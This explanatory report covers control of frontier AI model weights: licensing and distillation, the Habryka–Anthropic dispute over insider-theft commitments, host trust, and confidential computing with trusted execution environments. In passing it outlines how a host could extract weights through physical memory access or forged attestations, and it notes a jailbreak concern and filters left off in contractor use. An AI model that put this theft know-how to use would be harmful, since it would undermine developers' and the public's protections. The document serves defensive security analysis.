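At the time, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters that Apple used none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. Amar Subramanya, who leads AI at Apple, said that the company had trained four of its new models on proprietary data and then refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* concluded that Apple had distilled Gemini rather than adopted it wholesale.

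These accounts are compatible. Federighi ruled out the models that Google sells to its customers, but not a version supplied only to Apple. Subramanya's description matches the main claim in The Information's report, that Apple may distil from Gemini. But Apple has not confirmed that it holds Gemini's weights, and it would not need them to refine a model on Gemini's outputs.

Holding the weights would make distillation more effective. A customer who queries a model through an API typically gets the finished text, perhaps with the scores of a few likely tokens. A company that runs the model can record the score of every possible token and generate as many examples as its machines allow. The student model can then be trained on the probability the teacher model gave each alternative, as well as on the word it produced. "Complete access" could mean this, or a copy that Apple's engineers can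 run but not open.

The two companies' roles are reversed for Apple's most capable model, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Google is the host, and Apple has to protect its own model and its users' data from Google's machines. According to MacRumors, Apple required a configuration in which the chips could not read the contents of its servers.

Neither company has published the licence, so it is not publicly known whether Apple would be allowed to keep using its smaller models if the collaboration ended, or to train later generations from them. In practice, Apple could presumably keep using the smaller models for some time, since they are separate files on devices that people already own.

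### Who owns a fine-tuned model, and who holds it

Few customers can negotiate as Apple did. Most get the standard terms and usually do no more to a model than fine-tune it. The customer supplies the examples, the developer supplies the original weights, and a host may do the computing, so it is not obvious who owns the fine-tuned weights.

Under Meta's Llama 3 licence, which Henderson and Lemley quote, the user owns the modifications they make "as between" the user and Meta, subject to Meta's ownership of the original materials. The phrase "as between" limits the promise to those two parties. If copyright does not cover weights, this ownership gives the user no claim against a stranger who obtains the modified model, and the user has to rely on keeping it secret.

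Ownership of that kind also comes with conditions. Llama 2's licence barred users from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta lifted that restriction with Llama 3.1 but required the makers of derived models to start their models' names with "Llama". Stability AI, which develops image generators, let users build on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium itself but barred them from using it to create or improve other foundational models.

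The customer may have a better claim to the training examples than to the weights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* notes that field-specific fine-tuning datasets are more likely than general ones to qualify for copyright as collective works. A law firm that assembled thousands of annotated contracts might therefore hold copyright in the collection, even if nobody owned the weights trained on it.

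Having the file is a separate matter and depends largely on whether the original model is open. Much fine-tuning uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of corrections. A layer's weights form a grid of numbers, W. LoRA uses W + BA in place of W, where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. A 4,096 by 4,096 W holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many.

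The corrections, called an adapter, do nothing without the original weights. A service that fine-tunes a closed model could give the customer the adapter without revealing the model, but the customer could not run the adapter anywhere else. Giving the customer the complete fine-tuned model would also give them the developer's weights.

When a customer fine-tunes a model on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon makes a private copy that the customer cannot download. Together AI, a cloud company that fine-tunes open-weight models such as Llama, lets customers download the weights, either as an adapter or merged with the original model. It can do this because the original is already publicly available. The customer can then move to another host or run the model on their own hardware, if the original developer's licence allows it. A customer who leaves Bedrock can take the training data but must pay to fine-tune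 again elsewhere, and must use a different model if no other host offers the same one for fine-tuning.

A customer that installs a model on its own machines has the weights from the start, but developers separate the right to hold them from the right to use them commercially. Mistral, a French developer, released the weights of its Large 2 model in July 2024 under a research licence. Anyone could download and modify them for research, but companies had to buy a separate licence to run the model in their business. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells private installations to companies, released its Command R+ model, also in 2024, for non-commercial use only.

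Such licences can also let people hold a model's weights without letting them distil it, that is, train another model on its outputs. According to Henderson and Lemley, Cohere's policy for Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with published weights, prohibited generating synthetic data for commercial purposes, including to train or improve other models. Commercial buyers negotiate their own terms with both companies, and those contracts are generally private.

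### What happens to the copies when the arrangement ends

A licence can end because its term runs out or because someone breaches it. Meta may terminate the Llama 3 licence if the user breaches its terms. The user must then delete the weights and stop using them, but Meta has no technical means of enforcing this.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires certain AI systems to place a hidden disclosure in the content they generate. If a developer learns that a licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer do this, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. For a downloaded model, revoking the licence means sending a notice, then suing if the licensee ignores it.

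Confidentiality agreements between companies commonly require the recipient to return or destroy what it received and to certify that it has done so. A host that deletes its working copies may still have others in backups, caches or another region. The host's certificate gives the developer grounds to sue if a copy turns up later, but doesn't prove that none exists.

Models derived from the original are harder to deal with. If Microsoft's licence expires at the end of 2032, deleting OpenAI's weights would not remove what Microsoft's own models had learned from them, and it is unclear from either public version of the terms whether Microsoft may keep such models. American regulators have ordered companies to delete derived models in consumer cases. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the algorithms it had built from users' pictures, as well as pictures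 it should not have kept. A developer that wants the same remedy against a former partner would do better to write it into the contract than to rely on a court to create it.

A former licensee that keeps a copy of the weights does less damage as the model ages. A model that leads the field in 2026 will probably be worth little by 2032, so the licensee loses more by no longer receiving new models than it gains by keeping an old one. This does not hold if the relationship ends suddenly, while the copy is still among the best available.

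A partner can become a competitor without breaking the contract. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, describes the three companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". The prospectus warns that they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models.

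Leaving the three clouds would be costly for Anthropic, because sales through them produced 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic must also pay Amazon $110 billion by 2036, Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing capacity, even if it leaves some of it idle. A serious breach by a host might release Anthropic from its commitment to that host, but that depends on terms that are not public. If Anthropic sued a host over a misused copy, it would be suing a company that supplies its computing capacity and sells its models. Amazon also owns roughly 9 per cent of Anthropic.

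If a developer goes bankrupt, a customer's position depends on what it holds. In an American bankruptcy, the trustee who takes over the company's affairs can reject contracts that are still running. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code protects licensees of intellectual property, including trade secrets. They may keep their existing rights for the rest of the licence if they keep paying royalties, but they cannot demand maintenance or updates. A company with licensed weights on its own servers could therefore keep using its existing version of the model.

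An API customer buys a service and holds no copy of the weights, so if the developer goes bankrupt, the customer loses access to the model when the trustee stops paying for the machines. The trustee can also sell the weights to raise money for creditors, possibly to a company the customer would never have chosen to deal with.

Software buyers have long used escrow agreements, which give them the source code if the supplier fails. Similar agreements could cover model weights, but they would create another copy that someone must protect. The customer would also need enough suitable chips to run the model, and few customers have enough for the largest models.

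## How much must a developer trust the company that hosts its model?

A developer can sue a host that misuses its weights, but only if it discovers the misuse. A host might copy and study the weights without leaving any trace the developer could see. How much protection a developer needs beyond the contract depends on what it thinks the host might do.

### Four assumptions about a host

The most trusting assumption a developer can make is that the host is honest and competent, so that the danger comes only from outsiders, such as hackers who break into the cloud or other customers who share its machines. The developer can then deliver its weights to a platform that the host operates, as Anthropic does with Bedrock, and rely on the protections any cloud customer gets: encryption of stored files, separation between accounts, outside audits and a contract.

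A developer may trust the company but not everyone who works there. An engineer could be bribed to steal the weights, or tricked into giving an attacker their login. The host wants to prevent such a theft as much as the developer does, so the developer can leave the host to police its own staff, provided it checks that the controls exist. Anthropic (2026), on its safety policy tracking page, lists controls that it planned for its own employees in 2024. They include removing permanent access to the weights, requiring a colleague's approval for temporary access, and planting fake weight files to expose intruders. Amazon's Mantle, which gives Amazon's engineers no way to log in, also suits a developer that trusts the company but not every employee.

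Those controls fail if the host company itself wants the weights. Its managers can tell staff to approve one another's requests, edit the logs or sign a different version of the software. The developer then needs protection that the host cannot switch off, which is the purpose of confidential computing. Without it, the developer can either run its own software on rented machines, where the host still controls the building and the hardware, or keep its best models off that host. A host that designs its own chips, as Amazon does, is harder to guard against, because the developer also has to trust the host's account of what the chips do.

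A government may also compel an honest host to hand over a developer's weights. The legal order overrides the contract and may forbid the host to tell the developer. To guard against this, the developer needs a host that is technically unable to hand over readable weights, or machines outside that government's reach. Neither protects a developer from its own government, which can go to the developer directly, as the US government did over Fable 5.

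### RAND's five security levels

Security specialists tend to ask how capable a thief the developer could stop. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 for RAND, an American research institute. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money and time, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class. They also identified 38 distinct methods of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for each class, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author of the report.

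| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their routine operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
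| SL5 | The same kind of organisation, in its top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, sets requirements for the scale's top level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scale to the know-how behind models, listing 44 ways to attack and defining five levels of their own.

In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues published a ranking of security priorities by more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. The last two would help against a dishonest host as well as outsiders.

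A host is hard to place on RAND's scale of security levels. A dishonest technician is an insider, whom SL3 should stop. A host company acting against the developer could mount a far larger operation, and it already has the building, the machines and the access logs. It also runs many of the measures that a developer would count towards a high level, such as guards, cameras and isolated networks. A rating for a model in a rented data centre therefore means little unless it is clear whether the host counts as one of the attackers.

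### What Anthropic promised about insiders

Anthropic set out its security promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that it first published in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. For these models, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees", but not states that specifically target Anthropic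 or about ten other groups with state-level resources.

A footnote to "internal employees" narrowed the promise. Anthropic would guard against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, defined as those with "persistent access" to "systems that process model weights", or the ability to request temporary access. It did not define "insider". This wording took effect on 14 May 2025. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the new protections, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records.

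Anthropic said it made the change because ASL-3 addressed the danger of large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (a prompting trick that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that the few employees who might be able to steal the model did not significantly affect the risk.

### Habryka's argument

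In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. He published it in November, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He had sent Anthropic an earlier version a month or two before.

Habryka reasoned that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and he saw no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Claude was available in so many of Amazon's and Google's cloud Regions that its weights had to be in many ordinary data centres. A senior executive who wanted the weights could arrange physical access for a team, for example by altering access logs or redirecting a new copy of the model to a different machine. The team could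 then read the weights from the machine's memory.

To support the last step, Habryka cited an Anthropic paper describing measures that would make such an attack close to impossible. Most of those measures were not standard practice in data centres, and he took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts did not fully comply with them either.

Habryka objected that Anthropic was not doing something it had promised, but he did not call the arrangement reckless. He was also unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. If rivals can steal a model, he reasoned, companies have less reason to spend billions racing to build one, and a government worried about a secret model can steal it to see how dangerous it is. He admitted that theft was a terrible substitute for proper inspection. It would also leave the thief with an unguarded copy.

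### Anthropic's replies

Two people at Anthropic answered in the comments. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models and had made no exception for cloud companies. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, wrote that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope because the May 2025 change had excluded sophisticated insiders. According to Habryka, Clinton later pointed to the same change.

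Karnofsky was treating some people at the cloud companies as insiders. He thought this category was natural because people with authorised access pose similar problems whoever employs them, and he found support in guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Habryka replied that he had discussed the question with between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders under that reading, while he and the others he asked had expected 50 to 100.

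Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He thought fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet the definition of a sophisticated insider. In a later reply he explained that he had used the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not know why the footnote referred to systems instead, even after asking around.

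The difference between the two readings matters for technicians who can log in to a server that processes weights but are not authorised to see the model. If they count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic did not break its promise, but the promise did not cover the people at a host who are best placed to steal the weights. If only people with authorised access count, Anthropic promised to withstand attacks by most of the host's staff. Karnofsky accepted that consequence. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against those people too, but he added that he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

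Habryka had the better reading of the text. The footnote was attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the change by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". A separate clause required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, so Anthropic had considered hosts and had not exempted them.

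The technical evidence on whether the weights were exposed was thinner. Another participant pointed to Nitro, the hardware and software beneath Amazon's cloud servers. Amazon says Nitro gives its personnel no way to reach customer data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design and found no sign that a cloud employee could do so. This is good evidence against access by a rogue employee, but much weaker evidence against access by a company that decides to build or configure some of its machines differently, which was Habryka's scenario.

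Habryka judged from his reading and from conversations with specialists that a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited physical access to a typical server could read the weights, but he had not demonstrated an attack. Outsiders could not check Clinton's assurance either, because the details were confidential.

Karnofsky's strongest point was that a theft by Microsoft or Google would do little to help the people he mainly worried about at that level of capability, who were individuals and small groups of terrorists. Habryka thought this a reasonable priority, but he wanted the policy to state openly that it was not designed to stop major American competitors. He suggested explicitly exempting large cloud companies or, failing that, replacing or clearly defining the word "insider".

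### Would a host try?

Habryka guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft. He put the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6 per cent, or about 2 per cent each if all three were equally likely to try. The chance of a successful theft would be lower, because an attempt could fail.

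Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He also doubted that executives would approve a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. On Twitter, the entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that the theft would almost certainly be a crime, that executives would go to prison and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any gain. Habryka answered that executives do sometimes commit crimes under pressure, citing Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

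He also gave Hodak a hypothetical example. Suppose that 30 per cent of Microsoft's market value depended on having the best model, that stealing the weights made this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught was 10 per cent. The expected gain would be 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent of the company's value. Getting caught would have to cost Microsoft more than 30 per cent of its value for the expected loss to exceed that gain. If the chance of getting caught were 50 per cent, a loss of just over 6 per cent would be enough.

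The calculation leaves out prison, which executives would face but shareholders would not. Still, it shows that the chance of detection matters most. A rival could hardly sell a stolen Claude under another name, because customers or Anthropic would probably recognise it. But if the rival studied the model's design or used it to train its own models, Anthropic would have little chance of noticing. On Bedrock, Anthropic would depend on Amazon to report any theft, including one by Amazon itself.

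The companies that host Claude also compete with it. Google and Amazon train their own models, and Microsoft may build on OpenAI's technology. Apple seems to have assumed it could not fully trust Google, because it reportedly required chips that hid their contents from the servers' operator.

Claude's hosts also have a lot to lose by stealing from Anthropic, which spends heavily with them and brings them customers. A host caught stealing from one developer would frighten the others. This is probably a strong deterrent at present, but it would weaken if one company's model got so far ahead that a rival host feared losing its whole business.

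### Four hosts instead of one

Adding hosts raises the risk of theft even if each one is trustworthy. Suppose a developer puts its model on four clouds, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of a theft by an outsider, an employee or the cloud company itself. If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. Over five years it rises to about 18 per cent.

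A weak host adds more risk than an extra secure one. If three of the clouds kept their 1 per cent risk and the fourth had a 5 per cent risk, the total yearly risk would be about 7.8 per cent. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's, but stressed that he was not confident.

The risks are unlikely to be fully independent, because several clouds use the same Nvidia chips and a flaw in those chips could expose the model on all of them at once. The yearly chance of losing the weights would be 1 per cent if thefts always happened at all four clouds together, and 4 per cent if they never overlapped.

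However, more hosts make the service more reliable. If each of the four had an independent 1 per cent chance of withdrawing the model in a given year, the chance of all four doing so that year would be one in 100 million. The developer earns money from each additional cloud, while other people suffer part of the harm if a dangerous model escapes.

Stolen weights can also be more dangerous than the model the host sells. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights from any host would have Mythos 5 too.

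### Hosts in the current policy

Karnofsky told Habryka that he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the wording. That version, 3.0, was a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which followed in July, no longer contains the list of attackers, the footnote on insiders or the clause about partners' environments. Most of the wording behind Habryka's charge that Anthropic was breaking its written promise is therefore gone, but nothing in the rewrite makes the weights safer at a host.

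Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, and the employee responsible for the policy still reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, to check that they are consistent with it. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection but had weakened its commitments for the future. For much more capable models, Anthropic used to require itself to reach RAND's SL4, which would protect against theft by states. It now recommends SL4 to the whole industry instead. Anthropic argues that a single careful company would fall behind if others did not follow, and Karnofsky has written that SL5 is not currently possible.

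Anthropic proposes that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic could stop counting them as threats, however much physical access they had. This makes sense for preventing catastrophes, because a rival that follows the same safety rules is unlikely to give a model to terrorists. But it would not prevent commercial theft, and a rival's secret copy would be another copy that someone else could steal.

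For the most capable models, Anthropic also recommends internal controls strong enough to stop a developer's chief executive from bypassing the developer's usage rules. It makes no equivalent recommendation about a host's chief executive.

Version 3 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. They must describe the security measures that protect each model they cover, but Anthropic may remove details about the organisations it works with or material it must keep private under contract. The public versions are therefore unlikely to show how a particular cloud company protects Claude.

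The August 2026 report did reveal gaps at Anthropic itself. rud.is notes that after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. The report also disclosed that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In 2025 Anthropic had expected unguarded use to come from jailbreaks rather than theft, but these exchanges required neither. A developer that moved its models from a host to its own machines would still need to monitor its own staff and contractors.

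Anthropic (2026) updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, on 19 October to add the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform. It explained that both mattered more as it built its own data centres and made more use of "bare-metal" machines, which run without a cloud company's usual layer of software. It aims to complete most of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. A developer using bare-metal machines has to trust much less of the host's software, but a host that owns the building still has physical access to the machines.

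The same update describes a trial of much stricter isolation. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much they slowed its staff, and it planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the corresponding physical controls, which matter most against whoever owns the building. Anthropic's contract to buy computing capacity from Amazon runs until 2036, so it will probably depend on outside hosts for years, whatever it builds itself.

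## Can a host run a model without being able to copy it?

A host can, up to a point, run a model without being able to copy it if the developer sends the weights encrypted and gives the key only to a machine that can prove what software it is running. Under this technique, called confidential computing, the host supplies the building and the machines and can start or stop the model, but its administrators have no ordinary way to read the weights. On recent Nvidia chips it can slow the model by as little as a few per cent. It gives much weaker protection against someone who can open the server and attach equipment to it, and the developer has to trust the company that made the chip.

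### How the weights reach a protected machine

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read every program's memory. So can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. Whoever controls either of them can copy a model's weights while the model runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the machine that the processor blocks the operating system and hypervisor from accessing.

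*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how a developer could use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to run a model on a host it does not trust. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the rest of the server, the network and the storage. The hardware keeps other software out of the TEE's memory and turns off debugging tools that could reveal what a program inside is doing. It can also produce an attestation, a signed document that identifies the software running in the TEE.

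Loading a model takes six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own systems, puts the decryption key in a key service and sends the encrypted file to the host.
2. The host starts the inference program inside a TEE. The hardware measures the program and the software beneath it, which means computing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can decrypt it.
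4. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurement and the public key, and the program sends it to the key service.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the ones the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the weights' key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and begins to answer prompts.

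The host's software carries all these messages but cannot use them. If the host's engineers changed the program to save the weights to disk, its measurement would change, the key service would not release the key, and the host would have only an encrypted file. It could keep that file in case someone later breaks the encryption or steals the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

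These measures protect only the copy that the host runs. The developer still has a readable copy from training, and an insecure backup of it would defeat the scheme. For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests destroying the readable copy once the encrypted one exists, or training inside a TEE as well, so that even the developer's staff never have a readable file.

### Extending the protection to the AI chip

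Intel has offered TEEs in its processors since 2015 and AMD since 2017. But in an AI server, the processor mostly prepares work for accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), which do the arithmetic with the weights. If the TEE covers only the processor, the weights are exposed once they reach the accelerator's memory. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Nvidia began researching a TEE for GPUs in about 2019 because one customer asked for it. Its H100 became the first GPU with a TEE in 2023.

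With Nvidia's chips, the GPU attests to its state and sets up an encrypted connection with a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the processor. The TEE decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them over the connection to the GPU, which decrypts them in its protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a version in which only the GPU can obtain the key to the weights, and the processor forwards data it cannot read.

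A chip without such features can still work with a processor's TEE if the server's hardware or hypervisor stops all other software from accessing the chip. The weights then travel from the processor to the chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight".

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, not all of which have TEEs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), published with the paper, sketches a design for chips without them. A small trusted program, the loader, runs in its own virtual machine, and only the loader can decrypt the weights. The rest of Anthropic's inference software treats the loader as if it were an accelerator, so engineers can change that software often without endangering the weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which ensures that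 several engineers have reviewed them.

Ideally, hardware would also encrypt the loader's memory so that the host's hypervisor could not read it. Anthropic found that methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, and said it would rely on its providers to secure their data centres and hypervisors in the meantime. The design could therefore stop a hacker who had broken into most of Anthropic's inference software, but probably not a host that altered its hypervisor to read the loader's memory. Anthropic called the work early and said it was too soon to predict what products might result.

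### What a developer still has to trust

The host has to guarantee that its hardware isolates the trusted execution environment, measures software correctly and keeps the attestation signing key secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat limits on the host's staff as an optional guarantee. An administrator who cannot log in to a virtual machine may still be able to duplicate it, shut it down or change its security settings, so a thorough host restricts those powers too.

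The security of the weights depends as much on where the key service runs as on the chip. Renting a key service from the host is easiest, because the large clouds' services can already check attestations. But an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud account could then change the rule for who may decrypt the weights, and the host could bypass the rule because it runs the service. A developer can avoid both dangers by running a key service on its own machines, but it then has to build the service securely and get the attestation checks right. A third option is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report on securing weights as requiring this at its two highest security levels.

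If the host writes the program that runs inside the TEE, it could hide a feature that sends the weights out, and if the developer writes it, the developer could do the same with customers' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that all the parties read the source code. Each party would then compile it separately, using a process that always gives the same result, and check that its copy matches the one in use.

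Companies have been slow to allow this kind of checking. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system for confidential inference, found that Apple publishes the software its private cloud servers run but only part of the source code. Google and Anthropic had published neither the software nor the source code for their designs.

Old software is another danger. A program with a known flaw still produces a valid measurement, so if the developer forgets to remove it from the approved list, the host can run the old version and use the flaw to extract the weights.

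Finally, the developer has to trust the chip maker, whose signature makes the attestation believable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trusted computing and AI, points out that nothing in the protocol stops a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to produce valid attestations for a fake TEE. A key service could not tell the fake from a real one and would send it the key to the weights, though the agency would not necessarily be able to read a TEE that was already running.

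The arrangement is safer if the company that attests to the hardware is not the host. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple's and Google's private AI services because each company runs the service and also controls the hardware that attests to it. Google's cloud customers now have a partial remedy, since Intel can independently verify the attestation for Confidential Space workloads before a key service releases any keys (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*).

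Apple's own arrangement with Google spreads trust more widely. Lugani and Narjala, who work for Google, write that Apple's servers in Google's cloud combine TEEs from Intel and Nvidia with a Google security chip. Apple and Google jointly engineered the open-source software that manages the servers. Google would probably need a flaw in Intel's or Nvidia's hardware, or help from one of those companies, to read Apple's model with software alone.

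### Which chips offer it in late 2026

If a developer runs its model on several kinds of chip, the model is only as well protected as it is on the least secure one. The main chips differ considerably in security.

| Chip | Protection for weights in use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | TEE on the GPU; Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs | Available |
| Google's other TPUs | Cannot join Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines | Seventh generation and earlier on sale |
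| Google TPU 8tx | AMD processor's TEE, extended to the TPU | Announced in November 2026, not yet on sale |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's server isolation and software attestation; no on-chip memory encryption like Nvidia's as of early 2026 | Available |
| AMD Instinct GPUs | Can connect to a processor's TEE; no TEE on the GPU itself as of early 2026 | Depends on the server |

Google's announcement of the TPU 8tx made part of elsiejang1's early-2026 survey out of date, because the survey had found on-chip protection only in Nvidia's GPUs. The TPU 8tx uses the same accelerator chip as Google's TPU 8t, a training system announced in April, but has an AMD processor instead of Google's own Axion. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests this was probably because Google's existing confidential machines all run on AMD or Intel processors. The AMD processor checks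 each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. According to AMD, the weights stay encrypted in the server's main memory and on the way to the TPU, and the hardware isolates them while the TPU works on them.

According to Infobae's *Google presentó un chip de IA que protege los datos confidenciales* (2026), a Google vice-president said the whole system attests to its state remotely. Few other details are public. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* found no specifications, prices or shipping dates, and in mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the 8tx as "Coming soon". AMD's part in the design gives a developer some assurance from outside Google, but Google still designs the TPU and owns the data centre.

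Google's cloud also offers Nvidia's protected GPUs, so a developer that insisted on a TEE in Google's data centres could use those today instead of TPUs, if it could get enough of them.

Amazon relies on Nitro, and AWS (2026) told an industry conference that Nitro's barriers against Amazon's own operators also cover AI accelerators. Since September 2025, customers have been able to check what software their rented servers are running, including servers with AI chips (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the customer builds a special system image, records its reference measurements, and can later compare a running server against them.

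For a developer that rents servers and controls its own software, this is useful evidence that nobody has tampered with that software. On Trainium, though, Amazon makes the AI chip, the security chip and the hypervisor, so the proof relies on Amazon vouching for itself. *OpenPcc* makes the same criticism of Apple's and Google's services.

### What the protection costs

Speed was long the main practical objection to confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown by running the same models with the protection on and off, on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel processors. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they published a detailed method and reported the bad results along with the good ones.

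| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| 72-billion-weight model on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% in most tests |
| 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs, long replies | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Part of the slowdown comes from encryption, and almost none comes from the arithmetic. The processor has to encrypt every instruction it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds each time. In one test with popular serving software, each step of generating text needed about 185 instructions, which would add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose by about that much, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Recording the whole step in advance and sending it as a single instruction removes nearly all of this delay. In a simplified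 test, this cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Standard software also loses time copying tokens back from the GPU. It normally copies each new token while the GPU computes the next one, but under protection the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker process, which eliminated most of the 34 to 39 per cent loss.

The remaining slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which reduced the speed of those connections by 10 to 18 per cent. This slows work more when the GPUs exchange data often. They do so constantly in training, which is why training slowed more. When the 229-billion-weight model ran on eight GPUs, reading a prompt required much more exchange than writing the reply, so short replies slowed most. Replies of 256 tokens came 14 per cent more slowly, and replies of 2,048 tokens about 1 per cent more slowly.

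Other estimates are higher. In their CloakLM paper on protecting weights in GPU memory, Jain and colleagues put the usual slowdown at 10 to 20 per cent and write that most inference runs without this protection. Allen and colleagues cite under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion weights and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. The figures are compatible because the slowdown depends heavily on the software and the model.

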